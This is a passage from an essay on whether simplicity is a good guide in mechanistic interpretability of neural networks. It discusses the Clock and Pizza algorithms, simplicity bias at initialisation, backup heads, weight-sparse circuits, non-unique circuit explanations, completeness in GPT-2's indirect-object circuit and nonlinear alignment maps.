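The network with ordinary attention fits the Clock on both tests, and the constant-attention network fits the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues also restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time and compared its scores with each formula. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores on each of the network's three main circles, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have taken 75% as fairly good support for it.

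The constant-attention network also needed its circles to work together. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. So even a correct account of one Pizza would not have fully explained the network, which ran several in parallel.

It isn't obvious which algorithm is simpler. The Clock has the shorter formula, and Zhong and colleagues describe the Pizza as less intuitive. But the Clock requires multiplication, while the Pizza can use absolute values, which a network can easily compute with its standard nonlinear function. If we measure simplicity by the operations available to the network's parts, the Pizza may be simpler. The same two networks could therefore count for or against a preference for simplicity, depending on a choice of measure that has nothing to do with either network.

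Sober's view fits this case well, because a specific fact about the networks helps predict the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention between constant and ordinary. Among those with circular arrangements, they found a fairly sharp boundary, with mostly Pizzas on the side closer to constant attention and mostly Clocks on the other. In wider networks, the boundary was closer to ordinary attention. They suggest that extra width helps the layers that compute the Pizza more than it helps attention. A researcher who knows a network's width and type of attention can use these results to guess which algorithm it learned, without deciding which algorithm is simpler.

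The study also includes an example of uncounted cases. Earlier work on this task had reported only circular arrangements of the numbers. All the networks Zhong and colleagues counted answered every validation example correctly, but only 34.31% of those with one layer had a circular arrangement by a strict numerical test. The proportion was about 10% for networks with two layers, 12% for three and 6% for four. These percentages depend on the range of settings they tried, and some networks may have narrowly missed the cut-off. In other networks the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these algorithms to later work. A track record based only on the circular networks would leave out about two-thirds of the one-layer networks and roughly nine-tenths of the deeper ones.

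## Do trained networks tend to work in simple ways?

Sober and Norton would want facts about networks before trusting simpler explanations of them, and the most promising facts are about training. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network's outputs fit the data. If this process usually produces simple mechanisms, researchers have a reason to prefer simple explanations of networks, even if the rest of nature is complicated.

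### Random weights and simple functions

Most of the evidence is about functions. A network's function is the full list of its outputs, one for each input, however the network computes them. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such strings.

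The researchers gave a network random weights, recorded which function it computed, and did this 100 million times. They scored each function's complexity by how well a standard compression method could shorten its string, as a computable substitute for program length. If every function were equally likely, almost all the samples would have looked patternless. Instead, simple functions came up far more often, in line with a bound from work published in 2018:

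P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is its complexity, and a and b are constants. When a is close to 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit on a function's probability. The prior discussed earlier, which halves with every bit, was an assumption about hypotheses in general, but something close to it has been measured in a kind of network.

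However, there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so complex functions are very numerous even though each one is improbable. The table shows the total probability of the functions at each complexity, relative to the total at K = 20.

| K | Number of functions | Total if each gets 2^(−K) | Total if each gets 2^(−0.9K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | about 10¹² | 1 | 16 |
| 100 | about 10²⁴ | 1 | 256 |

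The two effects cancel under the full bias, making every level of complexity equally likely, but complex functions dominate if the bias is slightly weaker. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution in their strongly biased networks. Huemer assumed a similar balance between simple and complex theories in his numerousness account.

To test whether this bias matters for learning, they weakened it in some networks by drawing the initial weights from a much wider range. They then trained the strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

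The initial bias seems to explain most of the difference, though changing the initial weights might also have changed how training proceeds. Mingard and colleagues could predict roughly how complex the trained networks' functions would be by multiplying the probability of getting each level of complexity from random weights by how well functions of that complexity fit the data.

The function that the strongly biased networks learned most often was also typically simpler than the target. So a researcher might be right to expect a simple function from such a network even when the data came from a more complicated rule.

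The same pattern appeared with two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but those networks were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues think that recent progress in large language models probably depends on other biases that come from the training algorithm. Their result is therefore strong evidence about small, fully connected networks but only suggestive for modern language models.

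It also doesn't mean that training favours networks with few parameters. In the experiments of *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training data.

### Weight decay and delayed generalisation

Many researchers train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so penalises the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay is part of a common explanation of "grokking", in which a network fits its training examples early on but starts to get new ones right only after much more training. A network that has memorised its answers may need larger weights than one that uses a general rule. If so, weight decay would keep pushing the network towards the rule after it has fitted all the training examples.

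If this explanation is right, it gives us some reason to expect trained networks to learn a general rule rather than a lookup table, at least on tasks that have a compact rule. But it doesn't give us reason to expect them to use fewer components. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the next layer needs that value multiplied by 1. Reading it from one neuron takes a weight of 1, with a weight decay penalty of 1² = 1. Reading half from each takes two weights of 0.5, with a penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so weight decay favours using both neurons.

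A penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights also does not always discourage duplicate neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation function leaves positive values unchanged, and the neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Its penalty is 2. Two copies of the neuron with all four weights at about 0.71 give the same output for positive inputs and also have a total penalty of 2.

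Nor does good performance on new examples tell us which rule a network learned, as the Clock and the Pizza showed.

### One function, many mechanisms

The probability P(f) includes all the weight settings that produce the function f, whatever mechanism those weights implement. The two XOR algorithms compute the same function, so the probability of XOR includes both networks that use three gates and networks that use five. We can't tell from the total how much comes from each. A simple function might even be probable partly because many different mechanisms compute it, in which case the bias towards simple functions would make the mechanism harder to guess.

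For example, a network could add 36 and 48 by combining two partial rules. One rule uses the last digits, 6 and 8, to determine that the answer ends in 4. Another uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to narrow the answer to between 80 and 88. Only 84 fits both. The network would need many more rules to add numbers with other digits and sizes, so a full description of its method would be much longer than a description of addition itself.

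A partial rule can also be simpler than the function it approximates. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes one in a small language model trained on Python code. The model had to predict whether a list needed one closing bracket or two, which depends on how deeply the list is nested. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets.

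Adding more text lowers the average, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they may also use an average. Someone who assumed that the model computes a simple function, the number of open brackets, would have predicted its behavior correctly on short lists but not on long ones.

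### Compensation after ablation

Networks can also have several mechanisms for the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2023 finding called the "hydra effect", in which researchers remove a component and the behaviour survives because other pathways compensate.

A well-known example comes from GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and in 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues assigned roles to 26 attention heads involved in it. Three are primary Name Movers, and another eight are backups that mainly take over after researchers ablate the primary ones (Senthil Kumar, 2026, *Circuit Condensation*).

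Tests on newer models also suggest that few connections are indispensable. Senthil Kumar looked for circuits in eight language models, from GPT-2 to models with 4 billion parameters, and switched off each circuit's connections one at a time. In the median circuit from an unmodified model, no single removal lowered accuracy by as much as five percentage points. Other connections may have compensated, or each connection may have contributed only a little. In either case, the models didn't seem to rely on a short chain of essential steps.

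Compensation doesn't show that a network's algorithm is complicated, since the backups might all do the same simple thing. In Lewis's terms, the network could have few kinds of mechanism but many instances of each. It does mean that a researcher who expects few components has no support from the simplicity of the function. (It also affects how we should interpret the smallest circuit that works, which the next section takes up.)

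### Circuit sizes in ordinary networks

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) measured circuits in DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's decisions about whether an image belonged to one class, such as "American alligator", after Zhang set all activations outside the circuit to their averages. The average circuit in the original model contained about 11,000 of the model's 74,160 nodes of the kind Zhang counted, or 15%.

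That number depends on the method and the units. The search may have missed smaller circuits, and many of the nodes might belong to one simple larger structure. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that an ordinary network makes each decision with a few neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that ordinary neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers between its attention layers) describe its computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. So researchers may not need to train a sparse autoencoder to get a compact description. But the result only compares the two descriptions with each other, and both could still be large.

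### Transformers with few nonzero weights

Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce small circuits, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The zeroed weights limit how many other components each neuron can read from or write to, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept across many places.

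They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could do the task to a fixed standard with every other node held at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well overall.

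The circuit for closing strings has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals. One indicates an opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Keeping only such circuits preserves performance on the tasks, while deleting them from the full model severely reduces it.

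Gao and colleagues analysed only three circuits by hand and chose them because they looked simple, so these don't show what a typical circuit is like. The comparison of circuit sizes across all 20 tasks is better evidence. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

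These simpler, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser also makes the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect models like these to match the most capable models.

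These drawbacks are evidence against the idea that ordinary networks already compute this sparsely. If they did, we might expect imposing the sparsity to have only minor drawbacks. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because some of the drawbacks come from the difficulty of training sparse networks and from running them on hardware designed for dense ones.

### Whether the small circuits are real

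A small circuit is evidence of a simple mechanism only if the full model uses it. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search for circuits could also find them for things the model didn't do. In one test, Drori changed a pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This makes no sense as English, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right. The ordinary task took about 10 nodes.

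Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could pass by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that met the standard. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right about 81% of the time but many of these circuits failed almost completely, so they must have left out something the model was using.

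Transformers also rescale their activations at each layer. When a search removes most of the nodes, this rescaling amplifies the ones that remain, so a few nodes can appear to do what originally took many. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. Zhang also found that, without a similar correction, the circuits of pruned models looked misleadingly small.

Drori blames the search method, not the sparse training, and it is unclear whether a better test of faithfulness would still show the sixteenfold difference. The sparse models' weights are mostly zero, but that doesn't guarantee that the few nodes a search returns correctly explain how the model does a task.

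### Removing weights after training

Zhang tested whether removing weights from a network after ordinary training brings the same benefit. Pruned versions of DeiT-III kept 30% or 10% of their weights and were trained further to recover some of their accuracy. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated groups. The circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

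The pruned models' circuits included a slightly larger share of nodes than the original's, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their own models' decisions equally well, so differences in accuracy don't explain the difference in size. Further training without pruning also enlarged the circuits, but by less.

Gao and colleagues used language models with a far smaller share of nonzero weights, so these results don't isolate the effect of training with sparse weights from the start. But they do show that a network with fewer weights doesn't necessarily have a simpler mechanism. Pruning simplified the circuits if we measure parsimony by the number of weights, but not if we measure it by the number of nodes a reader has to understand.

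### Circuit Condensation

Senthil Kumar instead starts with an ordinary language model and trains it to carry out one chosen behaviour with fewer connections. The components are attention heads and MLP layers. In each round, the method does the following:

1. It ranks the remaining connections by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. It cuts the weakest, initially 30% of them.
3. It trains a small set of additional weights so that the reduced circuit reproduces the original model's outputs.
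4. It keeps the cut if accuracy falls by no more than five percentage points and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises by no more than 5% on a separate set of texts. Otherwise, it undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar tried this on four behaviours in each of eight models. In 30 of the 32 cases, the circuit was smaller than the one the best standard method found in the unmodified model. On average it was 8.1 times smaller. The final circuits ranged from 3 to 1,976 connections, so some behaviours remained far from simple.

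The most informative comparison was with the same search run without changing any weights. That search found larger circuits in 29 of the 32 cases, by an average factor of 7.4. If the unmodified models had already relied only on the small circuits, the search should have found them without the training. The training therefore seems to have created most of the simplicity.

However, the standard method had already picked out nearly all the connections in the condensed circuits when it was applied to the unmodified models. A plausible interpretation is that the original models used these connections together with many others, and training made the models rely on them more.

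On the task with Mary and John, the circuit found by the standard method needed 61 of GPT-2's attention heads, while the condensed circuit needed 24. In Wang and colleagues' simple algorithm for the task, one group of heads carries a particular value. When Senthil Kumar swapped that value, the answer changed as predicted in 93% of pairs in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the unmodified model. The algorithm therefore describes the condensed circuit better than it describes the unmodified model, which is the one people originally wanted to explain.

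Condensation also made the models worse at predicting text, raising their perplexity by a median of 9% on WikiText-2, a set of texts the procedure never used. Counting connections leaves out the computation inside each head or MLP layer and in the additional weights. So the condensed circuits have fewer connections, but they may not have a shorter full description.

### What training gives us reason to expect

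The evidence suggests that an ordinarily trained network will learn a fairly simple function when its data have a simple structure. This justifies some confidence in simple predictions about untested inputs, particularly for small networks like those Mingard and colleagues studied. I wouldn't assume that the network also has few components, because ordinary training can produce backup components and large circuits even for simple tasks.

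There is much better reason to expect few components when the training method itself limits them. If someone had trained the XOR network as Gao and colleagues trained their sparsest models, a researcher would have good reason to give some probability to SAME having exactly zero effect on the output, because nearly all the weights in those models are exactly zero. Two neurons involved in the same task may be more likely than most to be connected, but she could also check the weight directly.

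Circuit Condensation gives a reason to expect a simple explanation only for the behaviour someone chose to condense. When Senthil Kumar condensed one of four behaviours, the circuits he then found for the other three were typically the same size as before.

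## Where the simplest explanation is not unique or not true

A researcher can have good reason to expect a simple mechanism in a network without knowing which one it is. Several explanations that pass her tests may be equally simple, or the simplest may leave out part of what the network does. In very small networks, a computer can list nearly all the candidate explanations, which shows how serious these problems are.

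### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues describe two strategies for explaining a network. Researchers using a "where-then-what" search first find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs, then try to work out what its parts compute. In a "what-then-where" search, they start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm's variables would.

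Both searches used an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, which has only 18 connections. For the where-then-what search, a program tried every possible circuit and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. It then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

The what-then-where search covered just two algorithms. It found 159 "perfect minimal mappings", which are ways of matching an algorithm's variables to neurons that give an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms had perfect mappings. The total of 159 seems unusually high, since networks of this size trained on a single logic gate averaged about 10 such mappings. The number of interpretations was not unusual, since those same networks averaged about 107,000.

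Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

Training a network on several tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons in each hidden layer on up to six gates at once. The number of explanations fell up to four gates, then showed no clear change. They had expected a fall because a network with more tasks should use its activations more efficiently. This is some reason to hope that large models, which learn a huge number of tasks, are less ambiguous than toy networks. But large models also have far more components, and we can't tell from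 these experiments which effect is stronger.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It was too big to search in full, so they searched its last few layers, which had three neurons each and a single output. They found 3,209 circuits that worked there, and each can be joined to the complete earlier layers to form a circuit for the whole network. So the ambiguity isn't limited to logic gates, although the part they searched was tiny.

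The exact numbers depend on what counts as an explanation. Some of the 85 circuits may be smaller ones with a harmless extra connection, which would make the total too high. But the main experiments also missed some explanations, because they skipped circuits that left out less than 30% of the network and the search excluded gates spread over several neurons. I wouldn't rely much on any particular number, but the overcounting would have to be enormous for the 45,543 interpretations to be only one.

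### Ties for the simplest explanation

Méloux and colleagues doubt that Occam's razor, applied by keeping only the sparsest circuits, is enough to choose an explanation. They ask whether we should dismiss an explanation because it has one more node than an entirely different one, and they report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments.

The circuit with 24 readings, from another XOR network of the same size, shows how ties arise. Twelve of the readings treat the first neuron as NAND and the second as NOR. The other twelve do the reverse. This is possible because both neurons are most active when both inputs are 0 and least active when both are 1, with the mixed inputs in between. Each neuron can be NAND or NOR, depending on where we draw the line between high and low:

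| Neuron | Line that makes it NAND | Line that makes it NOR |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.003 | 0.321 |
| Second | 0.230 | 0.693 |

Every reading in one half has a partner in the other half with the same gates swapped, so we can't choose between the two by counting gates. A better description might be that both neurons roughly record how many inputs are on. Méloux and colleagues didn't consider this description because they only allowed variables with two values.

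The two neurons don't have identical weights, so a researcher might still find a reason to prefer one reading, such as a wider gap between the activations on either side of the line. If two components are exactly alike, no such reason is available. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this for a network with an input X that is 0 or 1, two internal components A and B that each copy X, and an output Y that is on when A or B is on. Y is therefore always equal to X. A circuit is faithful if Y still equals X when we hold everything outside the circuit at 0. If X is 1 with probability p, the four possible circuits have these errors:

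| Circuit | Y when X = 0 | Y when X = 1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0 | 0 | p |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The smallest faithful circuits are {A} and {B}. The argument that simplicity can't choose between them has four steps:

1. Exchange A and B throughout the network. Both copy X, and "A or B" means the same as "B or A", so the result is the same network.
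2. This exchange turns the circuit {A} into the circuit {B}. If {A} reproduces the outputs, {B} must do so equally well.
3. Suppose we score explanations using only properties that the exchange doesn't affect. The number of components is one, and so is description length in any language that treats A and B alike. Then {A} and {B} get the same score.
4. No preference based on such a score can favour {A} over {B} or {B} over {A}.

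The same applies to probabilities. If the prior treats A and B alike, {A} and {B} start out equally probable. The outputs are certain under both, so observing the outputs leaves {A} and {B} equally probable.

A researcher could break a tie between two equally simple explanations by preferring whichever component comes first in her list. Her choice would not be evidence about the network, because she would have made the opposite choice if she had numbered the components differently.

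*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that no preference of this kind can select a unique explanation, which is slightly too strong. A preference for the largest faithful circuit treats A and B alike and selects {A, B}. The proof shows only that such a preference can't choose between {A} and {B}, but those are the two circuits that remain if we prefer small ones.

Exact symmetry is probably rare among the components of a trained network. If two components are nearly alike, a tiny difference in their weights may make an explanation that cites one slightly simpler than an explanation that cites the other. There is no obvious reason why so small a difference would determine which one the network uses.

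### A smallest circuit that leaves out half the mechanism

If two attention heads, A and B, can each make a language model answer "Mary" on their own, neither the circuit {A} nor the circuit {B} fully explains how the model produces that answer. Suppose a researcher finds that {A} reproduces the answer by itself and that no smaller circuit does. She concludes that head A produces the answer, and predicts that removing A from the whole model will destroy the behaviour. When she removes it, the model still answers "Mary" because B is still there.

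This is overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. The researcher was right that A is sufficient, but wrong to infer that it was the only sufficient pathway. Under the agnostic razor, she can leave B out of a claim about what is sufficient, but she would need the atheistic razor to deny that B contributes.

Even when there is no tie, the simplest explanation can be false. Suppose the second pathway needs a chain of three heads instead of the single head B. Then {A} is the only smallest faithful circuit, but the model still doesn't produce "Mary" through A alone, and removing A still doesn't change the output.

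*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the paper in which Wang and colleagues identified GPT-2's circuit for the task with Mary and John, introduced a criterion called completeness to catch this kind of mistake. A complete circuit behaves like the whole model even after we remove the same parts from both. Let M be the model, C the circuit and F a measure of how well something performs the task. For every set K of components in C, the incompleteness score

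|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example with two heads, let F be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't:

| Circuit C | Removed components K | F(C without K) | F(M without K) | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A} | A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} | A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary faithfulness test covers only cases where K is empty, so {A} passes. Removing A shows that {A} is missing a pathway, while {A, B} passes every test.

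Completeness alone would allow a circuit full of useless parts, so Wang and colleagues combined it with a definition of minimality under which a component belongs in the circuit if it matters once some set of other components is removed. Heads A and B each matter once the other is removed, so {A, B} counts as minimal even though either head is enough. The stricter grades of minimality described earlier would all reject {A, B} because it stays faithful after losing a component. A circuit reported as "minimal" could therefore contain either one pathway or all of them.

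### Completeness in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues needed this criterion because the backup heads described earlier can take over from the primary Name Mover heads. When they removed all three primary heads at once, they expected the behaviour to fail, but the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%. They suggest that GPT-2 may have learned to compensate in this way because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network.

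Wang and colleagues found a full circuit of 26 heads that recovered 87% of the model's performance. They also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, among others. The model scored 3.56, and the simpler circuit came within 0.1 of that score, while the full circuit came within 0.46. Someone who wanted a small circuit with faithful outputs would have preferred the simpler one. But it stopped behaving like the model when they removed random sets of heads, or all the heads with a particular role.

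The full circuit did well on those tests but not on a harder one. A search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the incompleteness score found sets that scored up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original performance. So the full circuit isn't complete either. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample, which couldn't prove that a circuit was complete.

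Backup heads also make it unclear what completeness should require. Suppose B were inactive until someone removed A. A alone would then produce the answer in the intact model, so {A} would correctly describe how the model normally works. But the table above would look the same, so we would still have to include B to pass the completeness test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes this kind of compensation from pathways that are active in parallel. A researcher could tell the two apart by checking whether B contributes anything before she removes A. An inactive backup belongs in the explanation if she wants to explain how the model would respond to damage, but not if she only wants to explain how it normally works.

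*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites a case in a production-scale language model. When the model writes out its reasoning before answering, several pathways generate the answer in parallel, each using a different part of the preceding text.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that this kind of redundancy leads to more than one faithful circuit. Suppose two sets of connections overlap little, and their effects on the model's scores for possible answers never differ by more than a small amount δ. If δ is less than half the margin by which the model's chosen answer outscores the others, both sets preserve the model's accuracy. The theorem treats the model as approximately linear and assumes that the redundancy exists, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are.

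*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* measures this in real models and finds more alternative circuits for uncertain answers than for confident ones. This is compatible with the theorem, which gives the conditions under which two circuits would both be accurate. A wide margin leaves room for larger differences between circuits, but the theorem doesn't establish how often a model contains such circuits. The study also reached opposite conclusions about the same neurons depending on whether it ablated them by setting them to zero or by replacing their activity with values from other inputs.

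### A simple algorithm with a complicated mapping

The explanations considered so far have mostly matched one variable to one neuron or head. Researchers often first convert a layer's activations into a new set of values, using a reversible function called an alignment map. They then swap one of the new values and apply the map in reverse to turn the result back into ordinary activations. Most published work allows only linear maps, in which each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones.

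We saw earlier that, with no limit on re-description, a network implements every algorithm that solves its task. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind and test it on language models. They assume that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer and, roughly, that each layer's activations can be set to produce any possible output.

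Roughly, these assumptions are enough because an alignment map can work like a lookup table. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, the map can convert each pattern into the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. After a swap, the reverse map can return whatever activations make the network give the output that the algorithm predicts. The interchange-intervention accuracy is then 100%, but only because we built the algorithm into the map.

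If the XOR network meets the assumptions, both the three-gate and the five-gate algorithm would score 100%, each with its own map. We could no longer tell them apart by swapping DIFFERENT, because "DIFFERENT" would refer to whatever made the map work.

The experiments suggest this is also a practical problem. On the task with Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to match the algorithm to language models with random weights, with 100% accuracy. They also matched it to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. On another task, the first layer looked like the best match for the algorithms tested when the maps were linear, but not when they were more powerful.

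Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers face a dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network encodes in some other way, and there is growing evidence that networks do this for some concepts. If they allow any map, they learn nothing from a perfect score. Researchers have no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy would justify a more complicated map.

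Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which is itself an assumption about simplicity. An explanation of this kind consists of an algorithm and a map, so a three-gate algorithm that needs an enormous lookup table as its map is not a simple explanation. We reject it because we expect the network to encode its variables in a fairly simple way. Interchange interventions can't justify that expectation on their own, because their results mean little until we have limited the maps. So a researcher who says she chose between two algorithms purely by experiment probably relied on simplicity when choosing which maps to allow.

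There are reasons to assume linear encoding besides a general faith in simplicity. Layers usually begin by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so the next layer can use a linearly encoded variable immediately. Sutter and colleagues would answer that networks also compute nonlinear functions, so we can't assume that everything they encode is linear. However, they also found that simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as training progressed. The complexity of the map therefore seems to carry information about what the network has learned, even though the accuracy score alone does not.

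### One explanation in two notations

Some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted are probably the same explanation in different words. In the network whose circuit had 24 readings, they also tried 56 formulas for XOR and found four that matched the network, with 12 mappings between them. If the inputs are x and y, two of these formulas are

(x NAND y) AND (x OR y),

NOT [(x AND y) OR (x NOR y)].

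The mappings place both formulas' intermediate values in the same neurons, but a value that is "on" in the first formula is "off" in the second. The formulas make the same prediction for every possible swap, so it doesn't matter which one we choose.

The other two formulas are related in the same way. If we merge each such pair, only six of the 12 mappings remain. Two of the six belong to the shorter algorithm, and they differ only in which of two neurons holds the value of x OR y. We still can't use simplicity to choose between these two, although they make different claims about the network.

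In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose the general principle that two interpretations are equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. The two formulas above are equivalent by this definition. The three-gate and five-gate algorithms are not, as long as we limit the permitted maps, because a network could copy DIFFERENT to its output and have no connection from SAME. That network would implement only the three-gate algorithm, so the two algorithms are competing explanations.

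It is harder to say whether the two mappings that put x OR y in different neurons count as one explanation or two. Sun and Toneva would count them as one interpretation in two locations, because they treat an interpretation as an algorithm, which a network can match in more than one way. Méloux and colleagues would call them incompatible, because their definition of incompatible explanations includes those that place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The difference matters to someone who plans to edit a neuron, but not to someone who only wants to know what the network computes.

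Whether two interpretations are equivalent also depends on how much detail they include and which maps we allow. If we only say that a network "computes XOR", both algorithms fit the description, so the interpretations no longer disagree. If we allow all maps, then by Sutter and colleagues' result every algorithm for a task fits the same networks, so they would all be equivalent. Sun and Toneva accept this, and argue that any definition of equivalence that ignored the level of detail would have absurd consequences.

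They also developed a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first identifying it. The method creates variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the interpretation. It then checks whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score of 0 means they always do, and a score of 1 means the method can't distinguish the two networks.

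To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They built a transformer for each procedure and made 100 variants of each transformer. Networks that used the same procedure had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures but only 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures, so the method seems to detect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

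Earlier researchers had found that, on the task with Mary and John, the small and medium versions of GPT-2 share one circuit and Pythia models share another. The method's results matched this. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, although two of the Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected.

These results are good evidence that rival algorithms can differ in more than notation. But the method measures similarity by how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into another's, so it relies on the same kind of simplicity assumption that Sutter and colleagues question. It also needs a circuit for each network, and that circuit may not be unique. Even if the method works perfectly, it can only show that two networks share an interpretation, not what that interpretation is.

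### Whether uniqueness matters

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task as if there could be only one. Méloux and colleagues give several examples from well-known papers, and suggest that researchers assume this partly because people like a single coherent story. Pluralists reply that we don't need a unique explanation.

Different explanations serve different purposes. One person may want to know which heads matter, while another wants a short description of the algorithm, and both explanations can be right. But this doesn't remove the conflicts described above, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour that had the same purpose and the same kind of simplification.

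They also compare the situation with classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. They say these posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. By Sun and Toneva's principle, two such theories might count as one explanation in two notations. The comparison therefore fits the two equivalent formulas for XOR much better than it fits the three-gate and five-gate algorithms, which make different predictions about swaps.

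On a more pragmatic version, some explanations do conflict, but they only need to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether some interventions mislead researchers by activating "dormant pathways", which the network doesn't normally use. Critics said the resulting explanations misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanations still let people predict and control what the network does. Both sides could be right, because they wanted different things from an explanation.

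I think the pragmatic reply succeeds when the explanations give the same answer for everything someone plans to do. If she only wants to predict the outputs of the model with heads A and B, she loses nothing by choosing {A} or {B} over {A, B}. But if she wants to stop the model from answering "Mary" and relies on {A}, she will remove one head and wrongly expect the behaviour to disappear. Only {A, B}, the largest of the three circuits, works for that purpose.

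## Which experiments can separate rival explanations

Removing head A is a good test of the circuits {A} and {A, B} because they predict different results. Researchers can easily misjudge whether two explanations make different predictions when one leaves some of its steps vague, as happened in a dispute over networks that learn to combine shuffles.

### Two accounts of the same networks

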